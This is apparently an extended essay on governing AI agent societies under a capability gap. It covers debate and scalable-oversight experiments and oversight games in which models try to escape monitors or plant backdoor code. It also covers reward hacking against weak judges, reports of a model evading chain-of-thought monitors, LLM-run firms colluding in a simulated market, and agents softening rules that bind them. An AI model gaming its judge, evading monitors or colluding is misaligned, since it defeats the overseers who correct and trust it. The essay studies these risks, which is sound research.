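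Piotr Konieczny was more hopeful. In a 2009 study of how Wikipedia developed its policy on verifying facts, he found many things that slowed the growth of an oligarchy. Members can also leave. In 2002, most contributors to the Spanish Wikipedia took the articles to their own server because they worried that the site might carry advertising. Like the Ethereum miners, they could leave because anyone was free to copy the shared work. This freedom weakens administrators when members can take what they value with them. A program that runs on its owner's hardware cannot leave unless it can copy itself elsewhere and pay for a computer there.

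### Who would hold the keys in a software society

Several parties could claim administrator control over a society of programs. The owner of the data centre can cut the power, the developer of a model can retrain every copy of it, and whoever holds the keys to the shared rules can rewrite them. If AI systems did the daily maintenance, as human engineers do now, they would have much of this control, whatever their formal rank.

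Schneider once hoped to take control away from individuals by giving the administrator's powers in each community to a rigid program. The program would use them only as the members' chosen procedures required, for instance after a vote to replace the moderator. He found this hard to build, and communities that tried similar systems suffered from hacking and from members who followed the rules literally while defeating their purpose. He now reluctantly favours an AI agent with administrator powers that follows a constitution written in ordinary language. Members without technical skills could write and amend the constitution, and a large enough majority could overrule the agent.

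Such an agent could take account of a rule's purpose, which The DAO's code could not. But a persuasive member might convince it to interpret a rule in their favor, and whoever trains or hosts the agent would still have power over the members. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, object that AI agents increasingly make the rules of a situation while acting in it. They warn against responding by adding ever more layers of software controllers, and want humans to lead the audits. They accept that machines decide far faster than people can supervise, so human auditors would need some way to make the machines wait.

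Administrators can divide control by requiring several keys for any change to the rules. If each keyholder has an independent 5 per cent chance of being corrupt and any change needs three of five keys, the chance that at least three holders are corrupt is about 0.1 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single keyholder. The risk rises back to 5 per cent if copies of one program hold all five keys and would all go wrong together.

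The number of keys can also be misleading. Ronin, a network that moved money for an online game, required five of nine keys to approve a withdrawal. One company, Sky Mavis, held four of the nine. It had also received temporary permission to use a fifth, and nobody had cancelled that permission when it was no longer needed. In March 2022, thieves who had broken into the company's systems used the five keys to take about $620 million, and nobody noticed for six days.

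## Judging agents more able than their overseers

The Ronin withdrawals were on a public ledger, but a record is no use to overseers until someone who understands it reads it. Many overseers understand less than the people they watch. Judges rule on surgery and bridge design, legislators question central bankers, and voters choose between economic policies that few of them could explain. The *capability gap* is the difference in ability between overseers and the people or programs they oversee.

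This is part of the *principal-agent problem*, which Patel expected to get worse between automated firms and their shareholders. The agent may not only want something different from the principal, who assigned the task, but also know more about it. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation knows whether the patient needs one, and the patient doesn't. Suppose that an agent gains g by cheating and loses L if caught. The overseer examines a share c of the work and recognises a share d of the cheating in it. Cheating does not pay if

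c × d × L > g.

If the penalty is ten times the gain, an overseer who examines half the work must recognise more than one in five of the cheats examined to deter cheating. An overseer who recognises only one in twenty cannot deter it even by examining everything, because the expected penalty is then only half the gain (0.05 × 10 = 0.5). A heavier penalty would help only if the agent had that much to lose.

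Human institutions have ways to catch more cheating without making the overseer an expert. In court, each side can hire a specialist to challenge the other side's specialist, so the judge has to follow objections rather than find them. Voters can see what has happened to prices without being able to assess a theory of inflation. Judges must give written reasons, so higher courts and other lawyers can look for mistakes. A legislature can dismiss a central banker even if none of its members could do the job.

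None of these methods is reliable on its own. Experts in a small profession may protect each other, bad results may have other causes or take years to appear, and the written reasons may not be the real ones. Dismissing an agent achieves little if the replacement is no better.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan measured how much the design of supervision matters. The Indian state of Gujarat required factories to have private auditors measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

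The researchers randomly chose half of 473 factories, assigned auditors to them by lot, and paid the auditors from a central fund. Engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements without warning, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely than those at the other factories to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

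The regulator in Gujarat gained because the auditors no longer depended on the factories and because someone could check the readings, even though its staff knew no more about chimneys than before. But the factories' advantage over the regulator was in information, not intelligence. Anyone with the right instrument could measure the smoke, but no comparable instrument exists for judging a plan that the overseer cannot follow.

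### Rost's six conditions

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. He draws six conditions from political theory and AI safety and applies them first to human institutions, where the capability gap is modest, and then to an imagined AI system far more capable than any person or human institution. This system tries to do its job, has authority only over a defined area such as monitoring treaties, and must have its mandate renewed regularly. Humans may legally override or dissolve it.

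| Condition | What it requires | Human example | With a very large gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | An algorithm used in criminal sentencing | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | The institution explains itself and faces sanctions | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators with six-month terms | Depends on technical progress |
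| Non-domination | People can contest its power, even if it never abuses that power | The European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Decisions stay at the lowest level that can handle them | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Its failure does not bring down everything else | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design might help |

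The sentencing example comes from Wisconsin, where the maker of a risk-scoring program kept its method secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court let judges keep using the scores, with warnings about their limits. The maker could end this secrecy by publishing the method. Rost thinks a far more capable AI would pose a different problem, because people might be unable to follow its reasoning even if they could see all of it.

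The two failures that look repairable are the AI gaining too much power and too much depending on a single system. If the AI does its first job well, legislatures have a reason to give it another, and each transfer of power may be democratic even though together they leave little for humans to decide. Courts could enforce written limits on its mandate. Having several AI systems check one another might avoid dependence on a single one.

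Rost's most original claim is that separate checks on an agent fail together once overseers can no longer evaluate it independently. Following the agent's reasons, judging its performance and knowing when to object all require some ability to do so, and losing it weakens legitimacy, accountability and non-domination at once. Extra checks then add little protection, as when copies of one program hold all the keys to a system. By contrast, a central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint someone else.

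### How far the argument reaches

Rost's argument is conceptual, and part of it is true by definition. He calls a gap "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the agent well enough for the usual checks to work, so it follows almost automatically that checks which need such an evaluation fail beyond that point. Experiments would have to establish how large a gap this takes, and the answer may differ between tasks. Rost also responds to the objection that he chose democratic standards a superhuman ruler was bound to fail. He points out that human institutions get mixed results on the same standards, so the standards can separate better arrangements from worse ones.

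He also writes about an AI that governs, but most AI agents today work for someone. The law can bind a citizen without her having to justify her thoughts to her neighbours, and the same would be true of an AI under human rule. Its overseers could refuse any work they could not check, or give it narrower tasks. Two of the failures, those of legitimacy and non-domination, are therefore less pressing for an AI that only serves. Accountability matters just as much, because a regulator has to judge an agent's performance whether it governs or works for someone.

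An off switch is a partial exception to the joint failure, since the overseer can press it without understanding the machine but still has to know when to press it.

### Agents that use and write the law

An AI that serves people may also come to govern them. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) describes AI agents as subjects, users and makers of law. He imagines a new company staffed by agents. One of them copies data from websites and may break the sites' terms of service, so in practice it obeys or violates the law even though it is not a legal person. It may also sign a contract to buy better data, and try to sue if the data never arrives. Agents are already helping to make law. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a law, written by ChatGPT, about water meters.

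Kolt doubts that punishment will restrain very capable agents. Officials could disable an agent or confiscate its assets, but its developers may not want to build in penalties that cost them money, and its motives may be so unlike a person's that the threat has no effect. He prefers agents that treat the law as a standard for their own conduct but, as with law-following AI, an agent may behave well only while someone is measuring it.

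On his account, checks could also fail together without a large capability gap. Agents that draft laws and agents that help judges interpret them may run on the same model, because only a few companies make the best models. A legislature and a court that relied on it would share its blind spots, even if human officials could understand every word it wrote. Using different models for the two jobs would reduce the risk, much as the lottery in Gujarat separated the auditors from the factories.

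An agent with influence over the rules might also soften those that apply to itself. Kolt's example of an AI helping to write its own rules is Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which credits several Claude models as contributors. Anthropic invited them to help, so they were not escaping its control. Over time, though, agents could write law faster than people can read it, or in terms people can't follow, leaving overseers with no standard of their own to apply. Kolt compares this to how corporations have shaped the laws that govern them. His forecast depends on humans continuing to hand this work to agents, which they can still decline to do.

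### People judging abler models

Experiments on *scalable oversight*, the supervision of AI systems by weaker people or models, measure how well these supervisors do now. The results for people working alone with a model are discouraging. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions that were hard for non-specialists and access to a version of GPT-4 that answered 75 per cent of the questions correctly. The participants knew that the model was right most of the time. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers, which helped when the model was wrong but did not improve overall accuracy.

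In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. An earlier experiment found that people working with a model could outperform both the model alone and people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed it and concluded that the participants probably succeeded partly because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more.

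*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar weakness on 122 questions that a model was unsure about. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Help of this kind is least useful when the model is wrong, which is when an overseer is needed. The gain in those cases was 5.3 points, which could easily be chance.

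Working habits matter as well. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) followed 20 professionals and found that experts more often broke up a task and reviewed the AI's work critically, while novices more often delegated the task and checked the result superficially. People who worked in ways that preserved their understanding tended to get less of the task done. A firm that wants work done quickly therefore has a reason to let its overseers lose the knowledge they need.

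### Debate between models

*Debate* borrows the courtroom practice of hearing rival experts. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a weaker judge chooses between them. Its inventors hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The questions concerned scientific and technical developments that few non-specialists know about, and roughly half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Advice from a single copy, which might be arguing for the wrong answer, did not help. The gain from debate is modest, since random guessing would give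 50 per cent.

Pooling the judgments of several people, giving more weight to the confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

AI judges did less well. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72 to 48 per cent. Carro and colleagues also set up panels of seven AI judges, instructing some to hold true beliefs and others false ones. Discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent on panels that mixed different models, but lowered it slightly, from 51 to 48 per cent, on panels made up of copies of one model. On the single-model panels, judges in the minority tended to adopt the majority's view whether or not it was right. A software society can easily add copies of a judge to a court, but using different models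 seems to help more.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They used programming and logic problems with answers a computer could verify. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In those three, the critic recognised mistakes better than the judge did, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion without checking it. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but it would make sense for human expert witnesses to help under the same conditions.

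A single critique provided most of the benefit in that study. Weaker judges may need a different format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3 per cent on average but slightly worsened stronger judges' results.

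### Training under a weaker judge

Developers use judges to train models as well as to check them, and a model in training has many chances to learn what its judge gets wrong. The result is *reward hacking*, in which the model learns to win approval instead of doing the task. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model to judge whether each solution was right. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

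The model's accuracy at mathematics improved at first, then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. The judge's evaluations also became shorter and more superficial. When the researchers added a critic, played by the same model, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7 instead of 72.6 per cent, and stayed close to that peak. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent. Staying near the peak matters more than the small gain, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

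Critics had a word limit, because without one they soon won almost every dispute by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge further and found that letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of the loss. They caution that their judge and solver were similar models, whereas humans overseeing a superhuman AI might fail in quite different ways. Mathematics also has right answers, but an overseer judging a policy or a legal opinion may have no standard as firm.

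### How success changes with the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the effect of the capability gap directly. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to stop it. Each model received Elo ratings, as in chess, for its skill on each side. If A is the rating of the model trying to escape and G that of the overseer, the overseer wins with probability

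1 / (1 + 10^((A − G)/400)).

The overseer wins half the time when the ratings are equal, and about one time in eleven when it is rated 400 points lower. Skill at a game does not rise at the same rate as general ability, so the same gap in general ability has different effects in different games. The table gives the estimated success rate of oversight when the overseen system is 400 points ahead in general ability.

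| Game | The overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the true answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find sabotage in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

In debate, greater general ability made the judges better but gave the debaters hardly any advantage. In the sabotage game, attackers gained more from greater ability than overseers did, mainly because more of their sabotage worked, not because they hid it better.

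These estimates can be applied to *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed, so a longer chain of supervisors is not always safer. Suppose that a game favours the overseer by 400 points when both sides have equal general ability, and that each side's skill at the game rises point for point with its general ability. By the formula, one step across a gap of 400 points succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Two steps of 200 succeed 76 per cent of the time each, or 58 per cent together. With four steps of 100, the chance that all succeed falls to 52 per cent.

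Engels and colleagues tested models that are now old, and pretending to escape in a story is very different from doing it, so the percentages are poor forecasts for today's systems. The differences between the games are more useful because they suggest that institutions can choose forms of oversight in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the agent.

### Replays and tests on copies

Overseers of software have some advantages that supervisors of people lack. An auditor can ask a loan officer why she refused an applicant, but he can't have her make the decision again under identical conditions. The operator of a program can restore the state it was in, change only the applicant's name and see whether the decision changes. The overseer needs to know that the name should not matter, but doesn't need to understand how the program reached its decision. This test may not work for a plan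 to reorganise an economy, because there may be no detail that the overseer knows should not matter.

A developer can also build a track record for a program before anyone relies on it, by giving copies of it thousands of problems with known answers. As with staged plots, the record is less informative if the program can recognise a test, and Kolt cites evidence that current agents often can. Dismissing a program is also faster than dismissing a person, though this helps only if the replacement is not another copy.

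Some overseers lack these powers. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) points out that an organisation using someone else's model may have a capable monitoring system but lack the records of the model's actions that the system needs. A hospital in that position could know less about its software than about its surgeons. Regulators could require suppliers to provide the records, as Gujarat required factories to let auditors in.

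### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. People or other programs can check these steps for signs of misconduct. This resembles a duty to give reasons, except that the model writes the steps as it works, not afterwards for an audience. The steps may not be a complete or accurate account of what happens inside the model. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

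In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation, which defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information when the model misbehaves. OpenAI tested the model both in ordinary conditions and when it had an incentive to evade the monitor.

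OpenAI concluded that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, based largely on tests in which it told the model to try. The company found no evidence that the model was hiding its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and it judged Astra less likely overall to violate safety and security restrictions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model can behave better while its reasoning becomes less readable. For a user today, the behavior may matter more, but an overseer is worse off overall. Good test results are most convincing when someone can also check why the model behaved well, particularly if it may know it is being tested. Overseers can still use replays and tests on copies when they can't read a model's reasoning, but these methods show only what the model does in the situations they thought to try.

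The decline is partly due to how companies choose to build their models. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, a design that passes data through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work before it writes anything. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because competitors might take the method further until nobody could follow their models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. The standard would have to bind competitors too, since a company that acted alone could lose business.

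## Experiments with institutions for AI agents

An overseer who cannot follow an agent's reasoning can still observe and penalise its behaviour. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose building institutions for AI agents on this basis. They expect capable agents to override their training and written instructions when a rule blocks a goal, so their scheme assumes nothing about what the agents want.

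The scheme centres on a governance graph, a public diagram of the statuses an agent can have and the permitted moves between them. In one version, an agent starts as active, repeated violations move it to warned, fined and suspended, and good conduct moves it back. A simpler version has only two statuses, active and suspended, so a small pricing anomaly brings the same penalty as running a cartel. A machine-readable rulebook, the manifest, lists the forbidden acts. One program, the Oracle, compares the agents' public actions with the manifest, and another, the Controller, imposes the penalties.

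Pierucci and colleagues borrow the distinction between norms and rules from the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom. A norm states what members must do, and a rule adds a penalty for those who don't. Guilt and reputation may not influence agents as they influence people, so the graph uses only penalties.

Pierucci and colleagues would set each penalty above the most that any agent could gain by breaking the rule, so that no agent profits by breaking it alone. Their proof does not cover agents who break rules together. It also leaves out what an agent could gain by disabling the Controller. Doing so would free the agent from every later penalty, which could be worth more than any fine.

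### Collusion in a simulated market

In a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the scheme in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and their total output determines the price. Two language models each ran a firm that could make two products, and each firm could make one of the products more cheaply than its rival. The models could not talk to each other, but they saw past outputs, prices and profits, and kept notes. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit.

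This study builds on an earlier one whose figures show why the firms might collude. Each product's price is 100 − Q/2, where Q is its total output. Each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and its rival's costs are the reverse. If the firms compete in both products, each earns about $1,444 a round. If each makes only the product it can make for less, prices rise from about $63 to $70 and each firm earns $1,800. A firm could earn $200 more in one round by also selling its rival's product, but it would then lose about $356 in every later round if the rival went back to competing. The firms can therefore sustain the split without communicating.

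A fine deters collusion, like other cheating, if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it is at least as large as the gain, here about $356 a round. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set the lightest fine at 35 per cent of a firm's profit for the round, or $630 in this example, which would deter collusion if the chance of paying it was at least 56 per cent. The heaviest fine took the whole profit and would deter collusion if the chance was at least 20 per cent.

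The market ran 90 times under each of three conditions. The first had no rules. The second added a written ban on collusion to the models' instructions, with a warning that someone might be monitoring them, but ignoring the ban had no consequences. The third used the governance graph, in which the Oracle and Controller enforced the rules and each firm received a notice of its standing every round.

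| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion, on a scale from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban did almost nothing to reduce collusion, and two firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The graph reduced collusion in all six combinations of models, through frequent punishment rather than by deterring the firms from the start. The Controller acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

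The scores probably overstate the improvement. The scale measures how far each firm specialises and how much of each product one firm makes, and the Oracle monitored the same statistics. The notices also advised firms to spread production across both products. A model could improve its score by following that advice without competing much harder on price. Total profits were 16 per cent lower than with no rules, but the fines caused some of that fall, so it is hard to tell how much customers would have gained. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

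Three of the six combinations paired models from different developers, and these pairs colluded about as much as two copies of one model did. This is evidence against relying on a mixture of models to prevent collusion, at least in a market with two firms and one obvious way to divide it. All the models were small and fast, with no clear gap in ability between them.

### A shared lake with no enforcer

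In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) left enforcement to the agents. In their simulation, GovSim, five copies of one language model share a resource, such as a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, learn what the others took, and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit.

If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake is full again the next month. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tons in the second month and 40 in the third, which is too little for every agent to take 12 again.

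GPT-4o did best of the fifteen models, but its groups preserved the resource for the full twelve months in only 8 of 15 runs. Most models' groups never did. They failed largely because the agents did not foresee the effect of their own catches. Groups did much better when their instructions stated what would happen if everyone took too much. Discussion reduced overuse by 21 per cent. Current models are far more capable and might preserve the resource easily, so the scores are weak evidence about today's agents. But the cause of the failures suggests that ability can help a group restrain itself, as Gavrilets and his colleagues inferred about early humans.

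In another version, four agents had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' profit. The resource then survived in 5 of 15 runs instead of 8, and a measure of equality fell from 94 to 72 out of 100. The four could only try to persuade the newcomer to take less, since they could not fine or expel it, and in one successful run they did persuade it. The newcomer was greedier than the others, but it was another copy of GPT-4o and so no more capable.

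*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses GovSim to study how relationships among agents affect cooperation. It again gives every member of a team the same model, because differences in ability might cause some agents to lead, defer to or exploit others. This precaution is sensible in a study of relationships, but a study of capable minorities would have to measure those effects.

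### Wealth, conquest and government

The members of GovSim start out equal, but *Toward Simulating Networked Societies with Formal Institutions Using AI Agents* (Richards, Cowser and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated society of twenty members, some of them much richer than others. In each round, every member decides how many of its tokens to keep, how many to give to others, which makes them richer, and how many to use to attack others and steal their wealth. A rich member's tokens have more effect than a poor member's. The members are algorithms that imitate how people play the game, rather than language models, which Richards and colleagues consider poor at such numerical choices.

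Institutions are also players, and they follow scripts for collecting fees, punishing attacks and sharing out wealth. Richards and colleagues first searched for the government that best served a given aim. When all members started with equal wealth, the best governments for the citizens held at most 3 per cent of society's wealth, because members could restrain each other. When four of the twenty members were thieves who coordinated their attacks on the weakest, the best governments held between 27 and 31 per cent, because citizens then benefited from a stronger enforcer.

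In the unequal society, the six richest members held more than 76 per cent of the wealth. A government that redistributed wealth according to merit reduced inequality sharply and left society 38 per cent richer than it would have been without a government. Fourteen of the twenty members could have gained from it, but the richest would have lost.

Richards and colleagues then let members join an institution that redistributed in this way, join one that paid members in proportion to their fees, or join neither.

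| | Redistributes by merit | Pays in proportion to fees | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support among the poorest class | 69.8% | 22.1% | 8.1% |
| Support among the richest class | 1.5% | 55.7% | 42.9% |
| Support among all members | 39.2% | 34.5% | 26.3% |
| Share of society's wealth that the institution held | 3.8% | 13.9% | – |

The redistributing institution had more supporters but much less wealth, and it usually lost when the two institutions fought. Power depended on wealth rather than numbers, as it depends on coercive strength in the model of power-weighted majorities. Still, the poor did far better with both institutions than with none, partly because the rich attacked them less. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and approaches 1 when one member has everything, rose from 0.59 to 0.72 without institutions and to 0.64 with them, so the institutions slowed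 the growth of inequality but did not reverse it.

In another test, one of the institutions robbed anyone who did not belong to it. About 87 per cent of the society's members joined it for safety, leaving it hardly anyone to rob, and the society prospered. This outcome depended on the institution accepting everyone who paid. A ruling group that could turn applicants away, like the 63 winners in the coalition model, could keep robbing the rest. The robbing institution did not grow strong when another institution was already powerful enough to defend its own members.

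The advantage in these simulations is wealth, not ability. Richards and colleagues caution that models with so many assumptions cannot prove a theory, and they use theirs to find possible gaps in existing theories.

### Software that refuses forbidden acts

Members of the market and the unequal society could break a rule and take the consequences. Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, studied a simulated mining settlement called Copperhollow, where software instead blocks forbidden acts. The software checks each attempted act against the true state of the world and records only valid ones in a permanent ledger. To find out which kinds of reliability come from the agents and which from the system around them, Marsden and colleagues changed one while leaving the other alone.

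They first altered the agents' minds by removing parts of the simple programs that normally control the agents, stopping and restarting agents in the middle of tasks, and replacing every agent's mind with a language model. The agents' behaviour changed greatly, but the ledger never accepted an invalid act or counted the same piece of work twice. After a restart, agents could recover their duties from the ledger even if they had lost all their memories.

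Marsden and colleagues also gave the original agents a report of a load of ore that did not exist. Agents that trusted the source tried to act on the report about 900 times in each run, while those that distrusted it never did. The software refused all 5,455 of these attempts, which protected the shared record but could not stop the agents from wasting their time.

Some of the successes are weaker evidence. The language model reported finished work 2,581 times and was always right, so there were no false reports for the check to catch. It was also only a mild test of the lock on items reserved by other agents, because it gave up after one to three refusals, whereas the original programs tried about 41 times.

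Marsden and colleagues then kept the agents' minds the same and changed the institution. Saboteurs in the settlement cut the mine's supports at night, and a tribunal, also a program, had to explain the collapses. It blamed an innocent inhabitant in 44 of 107 cases of real sabotage. The researchers then added one rule, which made the tribunal track what a warning sign had shown earlier and look more closely if it suddenly changed. False accusations fell to 4, and correct verdicts rose from 35 to 75. The inhabitants' beliefs made the tribunal less accurate when nobody had seen the crime and more accurate when there was a real eyewitness.

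The experiments suggest that the software kept the record valid, while the efficiency of the work came from the agents. But Marsden and colleagues had designed the software to keep the record valid, and they say they did not test it against a capable agent searching for a way around it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were searching in this way, and they found flaws that nobody had planted for a test.

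### Stronger models against weaker ones

Few published experiments pit stronger models against weaker ones, and most of those study bargaining, not voting or government. Anthropic's *Project Deal* comes closest to everyday life. In December 2025, the company gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude agents trade the employees' belongings for them. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*, Anthropic ran four versions of the market. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, the company randomly assigned each person either Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model.

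VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that Opus agents completed about two more deals each than Haiku agents. They also sold items for $2.68 more on average and bought them for $2.45 less. The 186 deals totaled just over $4,000, or about $22 each, so the better model's advantage was roughly a tenth of the average price, whether buying or selling.

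Both sides had to agree to a deal, but consent protects people only from deals they recognise as bad. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the people with weaker agents did not know they were losing out. A complaints office would therefore have helped them very little, but an administrator who compared prices across agents could have found the disadvantage.

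*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found the same pattern among older models in simulated shopping, where one side's gain was the other's loss. Stronger models got lower prices as buyers and higher prices as sellers, and bargaining skill rose with model size. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, its discounts differed by up to 14.9 per cent depending on which model was selling.

A larger gap does not always bring a proportionate advantage. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood the information but did not reliably get better deals. Opening offers mattered more than what each side valued. Cosentino and colleagues also tried a rule that made agents name what they wanted in return before conceding anything. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient.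 If opening offers matter this much, rules about who makes the first one might do more to help a weaker bargainer.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied nine models in three tiers of ability, bargaining over supply contracts. Overall, they reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time and obtained 95.4 per cent of the greatest possible joint profit, if delay cost nothing. The strongest tier took 3.25 rounds on average and the weakest 2.75. In some deals, one side accepted a contract that was bound to lose it money. A rule that blocked such contracts would protect weaker models from their worst mistakes, but these deals accounted for only about an eighth of the lost profit. Most of the rest came from contracts that were acceptable to both sides but could have produced more joint profit.

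These studies show that a stronger model has an advantage over a weaker one when the rules are simple, and that the loser may not notice it. None of them appears to have tested a stronger model against a weaker one under two different sets of rules to see whether one set narrowed the advantage.

### What the agents could do to the rules

The results also depend on how much the members could do about the rules and about whoever enforced them.

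| Experiment | Could members break the rules? | Who enforced them? | Was the enforcer abler than the members? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cournot market | Yes, if they accepted the fines | A fixed program | No, but it saw every firm's output |
| GovSim | Yes, since agreements were only promises | The other members | No, they all used the same model |
| Wealth and conquest | Yes, by attacking others or withholding fees | Institutions that followed scripts | No, their strength came from wealth |
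| Copperhollow | No, they could only try | A fixed program | No, but it knew the true state of the world |
| Project Deal | They could only bargain within them | Anthropic ran the market, and either side could refuse a deal | No rule required anyone to judge the bargaining |

None of the experiments let a member make copies of itself. The route-planning simulation in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* included copies, but its programs had no reason to cheat.

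In the market and in Copperhollow, simple programs policed language models that were far more capable in general. This is encouraging, but the violations were easy to measure, as was the smoke from Gujarat's factories. A program could calculate a firm's share of output or check whether a load of ore existed.

The members also could not control or escape the enforcing programs. A firm could not change the Oracle's thresholds, bribe the Controller or move to another market. So the experiments tested weak enforcers that had complete administrator control, which is an easier case than one where a capable agent can deceive or replace a weak enforcer.

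### Two larger designs

In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) considers agents that find each other across the internet without a central operator, rather than agents in a single market. Ruan draws on the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that every lasting society must secure resources, pursue common goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. The paper combines each of these functions with itself and each of the others to get sixteen institutions, including ones for production, legislation, courts and education. In this design, the institutions that preserve values should direct the rest, much as a thermostat controls a furnace that uses far more energy.

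Ruan then asked four yes-or-no questions about each institution in the network around OpenClaw, a popular system for running AI agents, which includes Moltbook. At most 19 per cent of the 64 answers were yes. The network had plenty of technical equipment but almost no active government, and Ruan found nothing that connected the parts. The score is based on one author's reading of public documents, and a different theory of society would have produced a different checklist. Ruan also accepts that deceptive agents will treat institutions as obstacles, so the design sets out what an agent society needs without showing that its members would comply.

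Ruan thinks that a society missing any of the four functions will not last. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues instead want the smallest graph that works, because every added standing or penalty makes an institution harder to understand and gives agents more to exploit. The market experiment gives some support to small designs for a single, well-defined offence, but it cannot show whether they would be enough for a whole society.

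*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes seven principles taken from research on human institutions. It treats them as hypotheses because agents may not respond to rules as people do. One principle is that members who use a shared service should contribute to it. Another is that judgments should come from sources that do not all share the same errors. Törnberg has built these into MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI agents. Operators, the people or organisations that run the agents, earn credits when their agents review papers and spend those credits to submit papers of their own. Reviewers should come from different operators and, where possible, different families of models.

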